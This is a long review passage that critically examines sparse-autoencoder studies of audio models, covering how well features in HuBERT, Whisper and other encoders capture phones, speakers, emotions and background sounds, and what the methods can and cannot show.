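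They also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, which each run seems to divide differently. This could explain the result for HuBERT's first layer, where much of the information may still be about continuous quantities, such as loudness and the balance of frequencies, that have no natural boundaries for an SAE to find. This explanation is a guess, because the IoU measure can't detect a shared region, but repeating the GPT-2 analysis on audio dictionaries would test it.

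An unstable feature can still be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose found that many features that appeared in only one training run had good explanations. A convincing label is therefore no evidence that a feature would appear again in another run. This matters for audio, where people have named most features from a single dictionary.

Stability across seeds is also separate from stability when the recording gets worse. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues degraded the input to seven audio encoders and found that one Whisper model's activation vectors kept their direction while the SAE features that a classifier relied on stopped being active.

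### Duplicates and neighbouring layers

The same measure can also find duplicates within one dictionary, meaning features that match another feature of the same SAE. In the last layer, HuBERT has 219 duplicates and Whisper has 230, under 4% of features in each case. Early Whisper layers have many more. On speech, there are 793 at layer 1, 755 at layer 4 and 787 at layer 7, or about one feature in eight. On music, layer 1 has 1,368. HuBERT has only 27 at layer 1 on speech. Duplicates may still be useful, because two features can be active on the same frames and vary separately in strength, but they mean that these Whisper dictionaries distinguish fewer sounds than their size suggests.

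Aparin and colleagues also compared each sampled layer with the next one in the table. For HuBERT, 92 features at layer 1 had a match at layer 4, 258 at layer 4 matched at layer 7, 453 at layer 7 matched at layer 10, and 1,466 at layer 10 matched at layer 12. The Whisper figures are 921, 1,296, 634 and 2,692. Part of the rise occurs because the last comparison spans two layers instead of three, and because only 419 of HuBERT's layer 1 features recur even when the SAE is retrained on the same layer, so few could be expected to match a different one. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that the encoders change their representation early and then settle.

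For comparison, Aparin and colleagues ran the same measure on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. Of 16,384 features, 2,901 to 3,365 (18% to 21%) had a match in the next sampled layer, and 2,734 to 7,825 (17% to 48%) were duplicates. They concluded that their own SAEs are less redundant and have comparable overlap between late layers.

The numbers support this, but the comparison is rough. The Gemma layers are four to six apart, which should lower their overlap. But the DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same random seed, which should raise it. The type of SAE also differs. The audio dictionaries use BatchTopK, while Neuronpedia's page for one Gemma dictionary of this size, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists its architecture as JumpReLU. The lower redundancy of the audio dictionaries could come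 from BatchTopK, their smaller size or the audio itself.

### HuBERT and Whisper share almost nothing

The lowest overlap in the study is between HuBERT and Whisper. On speech, 50 HuBERT features had a match in Whisper at layer 1, 95 at layer 4, 65 at layer 7, 125 at layer 10 and 180 at layer 12, still under 3% of the dictionary. On music, the overlap fell with depth, from 44 features to 6.

At layer 10, 4,295 HuBERT features recurred with a new seed, but only 125 had a counterpart in Whisper, so unstable training can't explain the mismatch between the two models. This casts doubt on the hope that SAEs will uncover universal features, a set that any good model of speech would have to learn. If SAEs found such a set, most of a feature catalogue compiled for HuBERT would also apply to Whisper.

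This disagreement doesn't show that the two models hold different information. Both have features that Aparin and colleagues could label with phones, so some of the disagreement must come from how each dictionary divides up speech or from timing. At this scale, a small timing difference alone can prevent a match. Suppose each model has a feature that is active for the four frames of an "m". If one starts a frame later than the other, they share three frames out of five, and the IoU of 0.6 counts as a match. If it starts two frames later, they share two out of six, and the IoU of 0.33 does not. Nobody has repeated the comparison with small shifts allowed, which would be easy to do.

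Aparin and colleagues think the likely cause is that the models had different training data and objectives. This is plausible, but HuBERT and Whisper differ in both, and also in how they process raw sound, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible. The overlap is tiny even on LibriSpeech, which HuBERT BASE was trained on and which should be easy for Whisper because it is clearly read English. This is weak evidence that unfamiliar test audio is not the main problem, although the training data may still have shaped which features each model learned.

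A proper control would be to train the same encoder twice on the same data and compare the dictionaries. *GSLM2* (2026), a project on language models that work directly with speech, suggests that this is feasible. It trained eight speech encoders that differed only in their random seed, then trained language models on the encoders' output. On every reported measure, retraining the encoder changed the results more than retraining the language model did. Encoders with identical data and objectives can evidently differ enough to affect the language models trained on their output, so some of the gap between HuBERT and Whisper might remain even if their training had been the same.

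Another check, which requires no training, is to compare SAE features within each model family. Whisper small and Whisper large-v3 share an objective, as do HuBERT BASE and HuBERT LARGE, and SAE dictionaries for all four are public. The models' vectors differ in size, but IoU still works because it depends only on when features are active. High overlap within each family would suggest that the low overlap between HuBERT and Whisper comes from their objectives or encoder designs. If overlap within families were just as low, the SAEs or the measure would be more likely causes.

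## Which phones and languages appear as features?

Phones are an obvious place to start when looking for speech features, because researchers already know roughly what the full list should be. English has about 40. Language models have no such list, so a person who labels a text feature "sarcasm" can't say how many other features ought to exist. Speech features are also easier to check. Forced alignment, which Lin and colleagues used on MelHuBERT, gives every encoder position a phone label, so researchers can count how often a feature is active on each phone.

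A feature thought to represent the phone "m" can be judged by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that are labelled "m", and recall is the share of all "m" positions where the feature is active. If a dictionary had one feature for each phone, each with high precision and recall, few people would doubt that the SAE had found phones.

Even an ideal feature would score below 100%, because the aligner's phone labels contain errors. The aligner works from expected pronunciations, so it may label the middle of "butter" as "t" even when an American speaker says something closer to a quick "d". Neighbouring phones also blend into each other, so the exact boundary between them is partly a convention. If a phone covers four encoder positions, moving one boundary by one position (20 milliseconds) changes a quarter of its labels.

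### Labelling features by phone

Aparin and colleagues ran this kind of test on the last encoder layer of Whisper small and HuBERT BASE. They aligned 1,000 recordings from LibriTTS, a collection of English audiobook speech, and labelled a feature with a phone if that phone made up more than half of the positions where the feature was active. They then used the labelled features to classify the positions in a test set of 1,000 LibriTTS recordings, with an accuracy of 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

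Those numbers come from a much more lenient scoring rule than the accuracy of a phone recogniser. A position counts as correct if any active feature has the right label, whatever the other active features are labelled. If features for "m", "n" and "b" are all active, the position is correct whether the phone is "m", "n" or "b". These dictionaries have 50 active features per position on average, so there can be many guesses. The test's threshold for counting a feature as active would reduce the number, but the paper doesn't give its value.

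The paper also has no chance baseline. A rough one is easy to calculate. Suppose there are 40 equally common labels and someone hands them out to the features at random. With $n$ labelled features active at a position, the probability that at least one is right is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{39}{40}\right)^{n},$$

which is 22% for 10 features, 53% for 30 and 72% for 50. So chance could be low or uncomfortably high, depending on a number that Aparin and colleagues don't report. Shuffling the real labels among the features and scoring again would settle it.

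Features that barely qualify for their labels could also produce a score like this. If three features are active, each is right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent, then at least one is right with probability $1 - 0.45^3$, or 91%. Real features' errors are surely not independent, but the example illustrates why 0.92 doesn't mean that a typical feature is 92% reliable.

The labelling rule tests only precision, so a feature that is active on ten positions in the whole collection, six of them "m", gets the label "m" even if it misses thousands of other "m"s. Aparin and colleagues don't report how many features received a label, or whether every phone has at least one. The experiment is still evidence that many features in both models are active mainly on one phone, since a feature unrelated to phones would rarely have a single phone on more than half of its active positions. Silence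 might be an exception, if the researchers counted it as a label, because pauses are common and easy to detect. The three-point gap between Whisper and HuBERT means little, as it could come from a difference in how many labelled features are active at once.

A smaller study, Parra's *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2025), reached a more cautious conclusion about single features. Parra trained an SAE on the output of the last MLP block in HuBERT LARGE, using the training recordings of TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences. These recordings gave 762,438 vectors, each covering 20 milliseconds, for a total of a little over four hours of sound. The AudioSAE recipe uses about 650 times as many vectors. Parra's dictionary has 4,096 entries, four times the length of each vector, and the L1 penalty was tuned until about 3% of the entries, or about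 120, were active at a time.

He took the features whose activations varied most and averaged each one's activation within each broad class of phone. Four of them (3233, 385, 2026 and 3623) were more active on affricates, the class that contains "ch" and "j". Others were more active on stops such as "p" and "t" than on vowels. Features 1627, 3320 and 170 were active on every class. He also clustered the sparse codes. A few clusters were clearly associated with silence, vowels or stops, but many were not strongly associated with any class.

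Parra concedes that the features are only partly monosemantic. Even that may overstate how selective they are, because a feature can have a higher average for affricates while also being active on many other sounds, and he gives no precision or recall. Both would have been easy to compute from TIMIT's hand-checked phone labels. He also presents the features' short bursts of activity as a sign that they detect discrete events, but his plots mark the positions where a feature exceeds its own 99th percentile, which every feature does on about 1% of positions by definition. Neighbouring positions tend to be similar, so the marked positions will usually cluster into bursts.

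Another reason not to generalise from this dictionary is that Parra used a version of HuBERT that was further trained on transcribed English. Its last layer was therefore shaped by transcripts, and this training directly favoured representing the sounds that distinguish words.

### Erasing one vowel

If phones have separate features, it should be possible to delete one phone and leave the others. Aparin and colleagues tried this on the vowels A, E, I, O and U in AVLetters2, which contains recordings of five speakers pronouncing the letters of the alphabet. They used the SAE for HuBERT's last layer.

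They ranked the features by Fisher score, which is high when the difference between a feature's average for "A" and its average for the other letters is large relative to its variation within each group. Then they removed features from the top of the ranking, training a new logistic regression classifier on the remaining features after each removal. They measured each classifier's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

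Removing 1,152 of the 6,144 features, about 19%, left the classifier hardly able to recognise "A". For the other vowels, the coefficient stayed above 0.75 until more than 27% of the features, or roughly 1,660, were gone. For about 500 removals in between, the classifier could still mostly recognise the other vowels but not "A". This is real evidence of separation, because recognition of all five vowels would have declined together if they depended equally on the same features.

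Erasing a concept takes 19-27% of the features, which is also evidence of a lot of redundancy. A fifth of a dictionary is a lot for one vowel out of five, although Aparin and colleagues write "only 19-27%" in the abstract. In the body of the paper they acknowledge that the share is large, and note that researchers have removed concepts from text models by suppressing only tens of features.

The estimate of redundancy depends heavily on the classifier. The figure of 1,152 comes from logistic regression with no penalty on large weights. With the standard L2 penalty on them, removing only 160 to 400 features erased a vowel. Aparin and colleagues prefer the larger figure because a penalised classifier may miss information that is still there. However, they had fewer training recordings than features, and they report that the unpenalised classifier converged poorly and was numerically unstable.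 Neither figure is a good estimate of how many features encode a vowel.

A reverse test started with no features and added the best ones first. One or two were enough to distinguish a vowel from the others with high accuracy. This is consistent with the erasure result because the features are redundant. Many of them each carry enough information to identify the vowel, so erasing it means removing them all. One or two coordinates of HuBERT's raw activations were also enough, so telling five spoken letters apart is evidently too easy a task to show that an SAE helps. The erasure test with the L2 penalty favours the SAE more, since it took fewer SAE features than raw coordinates to erase a vowel.

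Aparin and colleagues chose vowels for their "simpler, atomic articulations", but in most accents of English the names of "A", "I" and "O" each glide from one vowel quality to another, and the name of "U" starts with the "y" of "yes". The name of "A" also ends close to the sound of "E". Some of the features that the test removed may therefore represent a glide, or part of a sound that two letter names share. Aparin and colleagues also changed only the classifier's input. They did not feed the edited features back into a model to see whether it would stop recognizing "A", so the result shows what information the features carry, not whether HuBERT uses it. The available example of a phone feature that changed a transcript is still Sadov's demonstration with "th" on a single clip.

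### One phone, many voices

One possible reason that a single vowel takes up hundreds of features is that an SAE learns narrower things than "A", such as "A" in a low voice or "A" at the start of a word. Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on two large speech encoders, SPEAR and WavLM, which learn from audio without transcripts. Each SAE had 5,120 features, with 256 active at a time, and was trained on a normalised average of all the encoder's layers.

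Their measure of phone information is much stricter than AudioSAE's. A separate classifier transcribes the phones in a recording from the features, and the phone error rate counts every wrong, missing and added phone, as word error rate does for words. For an ordinary SAE on SPEAR, the error rate on clean audiobook speech was 6.00%. For WavLM it was 6.84%, compared with 6.08% from the raw activations. So a sparse code can keep nearly all of the phone information. This is a firmer result than the 0.92 above, although it applies to all the features together, not to any single feature.

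The same ordinary SAE on SPEAR also let a classifier identify which of 251 speakers was talking with 99.6% accuracy. That alone doesn't show that the same features encode both phones and voices, so Guta and colleagues tried to separate the two. They assigned 4,096 features to a linguistic group and 1,024 to a second group for the speaker's voice, emotion and intonation, then trained the SAE so that phones could be predicted from the first group and the speaker from the second. They also added adversaries, which are classifiers that try to recover the wrong kind of information from each group while the SAE is trained to make them fail. The table gives results for SPEAR.

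| Features that the classifier reads | Phone error rate | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|
| All features, ordinary SAE | 6.00% | 99.6% |
| Linguistic group, no adversaries | 4.49% | 99.8% |
| Linguistic group, with adversaries | 10.02% | 6.2% |
| Second group, with adversaries | 99.60% | 99.8% |

In the second row, the group of features trained to carry phones did so very well, but the speaker could still be identified from it almost perfectly. Only adding the adversaries removed the speaker information, and that raised the phone error rate to 10.02%. Features that carry phones evidently carry voices as well unless something prevents it. A feature labelled "m" in an ordinary dictionary may well represent "m" as certain people say it, but this is a guess, because Guta and colleagues didn't look at single features.

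They then swapped the linguistic group of features between recordings in 250 pairs of similar length by different speakers. They stretched or compressed one recording's features to match the other's timing and rebuilt the SPEAR activations from the mixture. A phone classifier identified the donor's phone in 99.10% of cases, while a speaker classifier still identified the original speaker in 96%. This shows that the two groups can be recombined, but the evidence again comes from classifiers. They did not run a speech recogniser or generator on the mixed activations.

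The separation also weakens outside audiobooks. When Guta and colleagues applied the SAE, unchanged, to podcast recordings from 700 speakers, the phone error rate from the linguistic group was 43.92%, and speakers could be identified from that group 12.82% of the time, about 90 times chance. Most importantly, the dictionary contains a phone group because its designers designed it to have one, so it shows that phones and voices can be separated but doesn't show that SPEAR itself represents them separately.

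### Where speech starts and stops

Some features mark where speech begins or ends. Aparin and colleagues found two in layer 11 of HuBERT, feature 3249 for beginnings and feature 3081 for ends. They took the features that are active much more often in speech than in music or other sounds, and for each one they averaged one-second pieces of spectrogram centred on its strongest activations. The average for feature 3249 was quiet before the centre and loud after it, and the average for feature 3081 was the reverse. They found similar features in several layers of both HuBERT and Whisper.

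The evidence that the features do this reliably is one waveform plotted with their activations. The paper doesn't count how many beginnings feature 3249 misses or how often it is active elsewhere. It is also unclear what the feature marks, because the paper describes the pair in one place as marking the beginning and end of speech and in another as found by searching for word boundaries. The difference matters because words in fluent speech often have no gap between them. Sadov's word-boundary feature in Whisper tiny is active at boundaries without a gap, where averaging spectrograms would show no change from quiet to loud. A simple test would be to play the model a cough or a door slam after a silence. If feature 3249 is active then too, it may be detecting a sudden rise in loudness more than the start of speech.

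### Do the features match brain activity?

Aparin and colleagues also compared features with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They used existing recordings from 19 people who each listened to 15 minutes of an audiobook. For every feature, they modelled the signal $r$ from one electrode at the back of the head as a delayed and weighted copy of the feature's activation $s$:

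$$r(t) = \sum_{\tau} w(\tau)\, s(t-\tau) + \varepsilon(t).$$

Here $w(\tau)$ is the weight at delay $\tau$, and $\varepsilon$ is what the model doesn't explain. For example, if the weight at 200 milliseconds is reliably different from zero, the EEG tends to rise or fall 200 milliseconds after the feature becomes active.

They tested 1,000 randomly chosen features from each model, all active at least once a second on average. They chose the best delays on six minutes of the recordings and ran the tests on the other nine, to avoid choosing and testing a delay on the same data. After they corrected for the number of tests, about 1% of the Whisper features (roughly ten) and 1.5% of the HuBERT features (roughly fifteen) had a significant relationship with the EEG. With this correction, chance alone would usually produce none, so the relationship is probably real for most of these features.

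The features could correlate with the EEG simply because both follow loudness. Aparin and colleagues kept EEG frequencies of 1 to 8 hertz, which are well known to follow the rise and fall of loudness in speech. Many of the significant features were active on particular vowels, and vowels are usually the loudest part of a syllable. The abstract describes the result as "alignment with human neural processing", but the paper doesn't report adding loudness to the model as a second input, which would show whether the features explain anything more. It also doesn't compare the features with raw HuBERT coordinates. Aparin and colleagues do acknowledge that one electrode and a linear model are a narrow basis for the result.

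The vowel features in this group were active on only some instances of their vowel. We would expect this combination of high precision and low recall if a dictionary divides each vowel among many features, and it fits the results on erasure and on voices.

### Languages

There is much less evidence for language features. In a comment under her post on Whisper tiny, Reid wrote that linear probes on the last two encoder blocks (2 and 3) suggested that the model learns whether a recording is in French and whether it contains speech. She gave no accuracy figures and said she hadn't looked into it further.

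The probes' success is unsurprising, because Whisper's decoder predicts the language before it writes the first word, so the encoder's output must contain that information in some form. Reid adds that a linear classifier can read it, and that it may already be there one block earlier. But if the French clips came from a different collection, with different microphones and rooms, a probe could tell them from the others without detecting anything about French. Recordings of bilingual people speaking both languages into the same microphone would rule this out.

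A probe also differs from a feature because it can combine hundreds of directions, whereas a language feature would have to be a single dictionary entry that is active on, for example, French and little else. None of the features that Reid or Sadov named by ear represents a language. The AudioSAE dictionaries are also a poor place to look for one, because most of the speech in their training data is English, and an entry for French does little to reduce an SAE's training loss if the data contains hardly any French.

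In the abstract of a paper on Whisper, Zachary Nicholas Houghton and his co-authors make a stronger claim, that the model's SAE features include both linguistic and non-linguistic ones and that steering with them works across languages. If a feature found in one language does change transcripts in the same way in another, that would be better evidence of a shared representation than any probe. Two important controls would be steering with unrelated features by the same amount, which Sadov did not report for his demonstrations, and holding Whisper's language marker fixed. If the marker can change, steering might only alter which language the decoder names at the start, and the decoder would then write the rest of the transcript in that language even if the feature had no further effect.

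## Are speakers, emotions and background sounds separate features?

Two studies of Whisper seem to conflict on whether its encoder represents a speaker's gender. A user of the forum LessWrong trained an SAE on the last encoder layer of Whisper tiny and tried to tell men from women using a few of the SAE's features, but recall for women was close to zero. Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoder of Whisper large-v3 and identified gender with 94.6% accuracy at layer 25.

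### Why the gender results differ

The choice of layer and the recordings are both unlikely causes. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) cites earlier probes that found gender in the final layer of Whisper's encoder, where the LessWrong user also looked. The recordings came from Common Voice, a collection of clips by volunteers, and *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024) reports that probes could easily separate women's and men's voices in Whisper's activations on Common Voice.

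Model size may matter, since Whisper tiny's activation vectors have less than a third as many dimensions as those of large-v3. A linear probe on the tiny model's raw activations would show whether it does.

The dictionary is a more likely cause. It had 1,152 entries, three times as many as the 384 numbers in the vector, and on average only 48% of them were inactive. About 600 entries were therefore active at once, more than the 384 numbers they were meant to explain, so the code was hardly sparse.

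The classifier, a random forest that combines many decision trees, also used only the top few features, whereas Glazer and colleagues' probes used every number in the vector, averaged over the recording. An imbalance between male and female clips could have made the result worse. If 80% of the training clips are of men, a classifier that always predicts "male" is right 80% of the time and has zero recall for women. The LessWrong result probably reflects the dictionary, the classifier or the mix of clips, so it is weak evidence that Whisper tiny lacks information about gender.

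Glazer and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify speakers' gender on 2,000 LibriSpeech recordings and tested it on 500. The probe scored 55.5% at layer 0, which suggests the two genders were about equally common in the test set. Its accuracy rose to 94.6% at a later layer. Men's and women's voices already differ in the audio, so this rise means the encoder turns that difference into a form a linear classifier can use.

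They also prompted Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same encoder, to name the speaker's gender in words, and it was right 87.8% of the time. They concluded that the model contains more information than its answers show. A simpler reading is that the encoder supplies the information and the language model doesn't use all of it.

### Noise and accent

The same kind of probe distinguished "clean" from "noisy" speech with 90.0% accuracy at layer 27, up from 58.4% at layer 0. However, the labels came from LibriSpeech's division into "clean" and "other", which depends on how hard a speaker's recordings are for a speech recogniser to transcribe. An unfamiliar accent or unclear pronunciation can put a recording with little background noise in "other", so the probe detects speech that is hard to transcribe rather than noise specifically.

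For accent, Glazer and colleagues report a best accuracy of 97.0% at layer 22, with speakers from New Zealand, the Welsh valleys, South Africa and India. Their appendix gives only 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. Such large changes between nearby layers are hard to believe, so the two sets of numbers probably come from different tests. The main result used 337 recordings, while every per-accent figure in the appendix is a multiple of 2%, which would fit 50 recordings per accent, or 200 in all. All of these accuracies are far above the 25% expected from guessing, but the 97.0% is best quoted alongside the appendix figures.

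Another weakness of accent tests is that each speaker normally has only one accent. If the same people appear in the training and test recordings, a probe can succeed by learning their voices. Glazer and colleagues don't report using different speakers for training and testing.

### Why a few features suffice but thousands must go

A probe can combine every number in a vector, so its success doesn't show whether gender or noise has its own feature. Aparin and colleagues tested this with their SAEs on four tasks. The gender task used 5,000 recordings from LibriTTS, and the task comparing clean and noisy speech also used 5,000. The other two covered five accents (American, British, Indian, Irish and Scottish), with 1,500 recordings each, and five emotions (anger, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral speech).

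As with the vowels, they ranked the features by Fisher score and either kept only the top *k* or removed them. This time, however, they trained the classifier on activations rebuilt from the remaining features. For gender and noise, 10 to 150 of the 6,144 features were enough to recover most of the accuracy. Accent and emotion took 500 to 3,000, or up to about half of the dictionary. Removing the information completely took about 2,000 features, a larger share than for the spoken vowel "A". Features chosen at random were less effective in both tests.

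These results are compatible because keeping and removing features answer different questions. An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose feature $i$ has averages for women and men that differ by $d_i$ standard deviations. If the features are independent and normally distributed, and the two genders are equally common, the best classifier has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i^2}\right),$$

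where $\Phi(x)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Let 10 strong features have $d = 1$ and 1,000 weak ones have $d = 0.2$. The 10 strong features alone give an accuracy of 94%. A single weak feature gives 54%, which is almost useless, but all 1,000 together give 99.9%, so removing the strong ones does no harm. To bring the accuracy down to 60%, a researcher would have to remove all but about six of the 1,010 features.

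Real features are not independent, which weakens the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Almost anything a person says sounds a little different in a higher voice, so hundreds of features can vary slightly with the speaker's gender even if none of them specifically represents gender. The figure of 2,000 therefore doesn't mean that the SAE has 2,000 features dedicated to each trait.

A trait spread across many SAE features may still take up little of the activation space. *On the Encoding of Gender* removed all linearly readable gender information from every layer of two other speech models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, without retraining either model. For two classes, erasing just the direction between the average activation for women and the average for men can be enough. Once the averages coincide, a linear classifier trained in the usual way can do no better than a constant guess. In the invented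 example, that one direction is spread across all 1,010 features. An SAE may be a poor tool for finding such a trait, because it splits among many features what a simpler method finds as one direction.

*Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) supports this view without an SAE. It averages the activations of Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM over each recording, then uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages vary most. The first direction correlated with both pitch and gender, and most later ones with only one or two properties of the voice. Shifting the activations along single directions and then synthesising speech from them changed pitch, loudness and some vocal tract resonances. It did not change jitter or shimmer, the small irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal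 cords to the next, even though jitter correlated with the first direction.

### Emotion

Emotion appears spread across many features in the tests by Aparin and colleagues, but concentrated in a few in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026). That study trained an SAE on a text-to-speech model and compared each emotion with neutral speech, using the same text and speaker. Only a small group of features was much more active in angry speech than in neutral speech. The study used the top six features for each emotion to steer the generated voice.

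The results disagree partly because the tests differ. Matching the text and speaker removes most differences unrelated to emotion, but these differences remained in the data Aparin and colleagues used for their classifier. Six features that push a voice towards anger also may not contain everything a listener could use to recognise anger. Aparin and colleagues found that emotion was sometimes easier to classify from the SAE's reconstruction than from the original activations. This result calls for caution because the emotional speech came from ESD, which was also in the SAE's training data and had the highest sampling weight.

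The clearest causal evidence concerns neurons. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) studied three models that answer questions about audio: Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Switching off the neurons selected for one emotion mainly reduced recognition of that emotion, and amplifying them biased the answers towards it. So some neurons in these models matter more for one emotion than for others, but they may also respond to other things.

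Guta and colleagues directly test whether emotion can be separated from words. In their routed SAE, one group of features is trained to carry phones and another to carry voice, emotion and intonation. The SAE separated voice from phones well. When they swapped the second group between two recordings, a classifier identified the speaker as the person whose features were swapped in 98% of the time, and 99.57% of the phones stayed the same. Emotion was harder to separate in their results for the SPEAR encoder on podcast recordings.

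| Property | Ordinary SAE | Linguistic group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker identified | 61.74% | 20.67% | 76.47% |
| Emotion, average recall | 65.25% | 51.71% | 67.40% |
| Pitch, correlation | 0.578 | 0.118 | 0.564 |
| Loudness, correlation | 0.944 | 0.781 | 0.918 |

Training against the leak removed most of the speaker and pitch information from the linguistic group, but much of the emotion and loudness information remained. This may be due to the task more than the method, because words express emotion and some phones are louder than others. Features that carry the words therefore can't be entirely free of emotion or loudness information.

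### Laughter, whispering and other events

A laugh or a sneeze starts and ends within a recording, so it's a more natural candidate for a single feature than a trait that lasts throughout. Aparin and colleagues searched for such features in a labelled set of 1,000 recordings. For each feature, they calculated the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at a series of activation thresholds. They counted the feature as a match if its F1 exceeded 0.5 at any threshold.

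| Sound | HuBERT BASE | Whisper small |
|---|---|---|
| Whispering | Layers 1–5 | None reported |
| Laughter | Layers 1–6 | Layers 1, 6 and 9 |
| Sighs and sneezing | Within layers 1–7 | Within layers 1–7 |
| Breathing, animal sounds | No reliable feature | No reliable feature |

The best feature for whispering, number 6106 in layer 4 of HuBERT, had a modest F1 of 0.6. A feature could get this score by being active on every whispered recording, even if 57% of the recordings it is active on contain no whispering. Aparin and colleagues chose the features and thresholds on the same recordings they scored and report no separate test set, so scores on new recordings would probably be lower. The result is better evidence that the feature tends to be active on whispering than that it can detect whispering.

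One proposed explanation for the two failures is that the encoders represent breathing and animal sounds in a distributed way. The labels could also be responsible. A dog's bark and a bird's song have little in common acoustically, so a feature for either would have low recall on "animal sounds" as a whole. A separate search with an audio captioning model found a feature for birds chirping, which is consistent with this. People also breathe audibly in recordings labelled only as speech, so the scoring would count a good breathing feature as wrong each time it was active on one of those breaths. Neither explanation has been tested, but both could be by labelling individual species and marking breaths in the recordings.

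### Speech, music and other sounds by layer

Aparin and colleagues also used two methods to sort features into three broad domains, speech, music and environmental sounds. The frame-level method measures the share of encoder positions where a feature is active, and the audio-level method measures the share of recordings where it is active at least once. Each method assigns a feature to a domain if its share there is larger than in the others, by at least 4 percentage points for frames and 30 for recordings.

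At the audio level in Whisper small, music features made up roughly 20 to 28% of the total, peaking around layer 5. Speech features peaked at about 13% in the middle layers and fell to a few percent by layer 7. At the frame level, speech features rose from about 2% at layer 6 to 3.5% at layer 7. Environmental features were rare in Whisper and nearly absent in HuBERT.

Aparin and colleagues take the change after layer 6 as a sign that Whisper starts to represent speech more locally. The frame-level and audio-level measures can also diverge simply because a feature's rare activations are spread over many tracks. For example, a feature that is active on 10% of speech positions and 1% of music positions is a speech feature at the frame level, but it has no domain at the audio level if that 1% is spread over most music tracks.

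The length of the recordings also affects which domain a feature is assigned to. If a feature is active on 1% of positions, regardless of what is playing, it has a 63% chance of being active at least once in a two-second clip (100 positions) and a 99% chance in a ten-second clip. That 36-point difference is enough to assign it to whichever domain has the longer recordings. Neighbouring positions are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the paper doesn't report cutting the recordings to one length. Music was also the largest part of the SAE's training data, which made the dictionary more likely to learn music features.

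Environmental features are scarce partly because of how features were counted. Aparin and colleagues compared the three domains in pairs as well as all at once, so a feature could be labelled "environmental" in one comparison and "music" in another. Nearly all the environmental features were also labelled as music, and the layer profile leaves out any feature with two labels. It would leave out a feature for bells, for example, which occur both in music and on the street.

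### Background noise in Whisper

Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) found in *Whisper-AT* that Whisper retains information about background noise, even though noise never appears in the transcript. They froze the model and trained a small classifier on its activations. The classifier could name the sounds in a recording with less than 1% extra computation. From the strong correlation between the activations and the background sounds, they inferred that Whisper recognises speech "conditioned on the noise type". The correlation shows that the information is available, but not that the decoder uses it.

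This finding prompted Sadov to look for noise features in Whisper large-v1. He trained a TopK SAE on the middle encoder block with AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds, and searched for features with ESC-50, a smaller one. He lists 11:

| Type | What the feature is active on |
|---|---|
| One kind of sound | Full-spectrum noise, mostly outdoors; laughter; keyboard clacking |
| Silence | A pause after a repeated sound; silence before a sound |
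| Several sounds | Bleating, laughter and bird calls; sirens, animal cries and infant cries; coughing and infant cries; coughing, laughter and sneezing; bells, buzzing and honking; bird and insect calls |

Six of the 11 features mix sounds that a person would name separately. Most of these mixtures combine acoustically similar sounds. Sirens and crying babies both produce loud tones that rise and fall, and coughs, laughs and sneezes are all sudden bursts of breath. The features seem to follow the shape of a sound more than its source. Laughter appears in two of the mixed features, so turning off the dedicated laughter feature would probably leave much of the information about laughter intact. Sadov named these features by ear, gives no precision or recall, and did not test whether changing any of them affects a transcript.

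### One vector per speaker

The most accurate single features come from a different kind of model, TitaNet, which recognises speakers by compressing a stretch of speech into one vector of 192 numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025) trained SAEs on about 1.1 million of these vectors, from about 29,000 speakers on calls to a customer support centre. To find features, they labelled recordings by hand, trained a logistic regression on the SAE's output, and chose the feature that mattered most to the regression. In a dictionary of 200 features with 20 active at a time, feature 15 identified Spanish with 99.2% precision and 95.5% recall, and feature 74 identified hold music with 92.3% precision and 99.1% recall.

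Feature 15 is the best-measured language feature in an audio model so far, but it may represent an accent as much as a language. Pluth and colleagues report that 91% of its false positives seemed to come from native Spanish speakers speaking English. That percentage must come from a larger set of recordings, because the reported precision implies only about three false positives in the test set of 800. The team found no feature for English, which most callers spoke, and suggests that the SAE treats it as the default.

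Pluth and colleagues also steered the feature, setting it to −1 for Spanish recordings and to 1 for English ones. Spanish recordings moved from 0.160 to −0.520 on a scale where positive values mean closer to the average Spanish vector than to the average English one. Ordinary English recordings averaged −0.091, so the change pushed the vectors well past normal English. The test is also weak evidence about what TitaNet does, because they measured only the rebuilt vector and not whether the system still recognised the speaker.

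In dictionaries of about 300 features or more, the Spanish feature split into one for men and one for women. The recall of the best single feature then fell to around 70%, which matches the share of women among the Spanish test recordings (279 of 400). Pluth and colleagues had left gender out of their search because the people labelling the recordings found it hard to judge. They saw no obvious features for pitch, volume, speaking rate or emotion, all of which vary continuously. They also found no clear sign that the SAE divided these traits into ranges, with one feature for each.

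## Why are features in sound hard to name and isolate?

Pluth and colleagues found their Spanish feature by labelling recordings by hand, which works only for properties that someone has thought to label. With text, researchers can name features automatically by giving a language model the passages on which a feature is most active and asking what they have in common. Thousands of features can be named this way without anyone reading the passages. Doing the same for sound requires a model that can process audio, and the quality of the names is limited by how well that model recognizes what is in the recordings.

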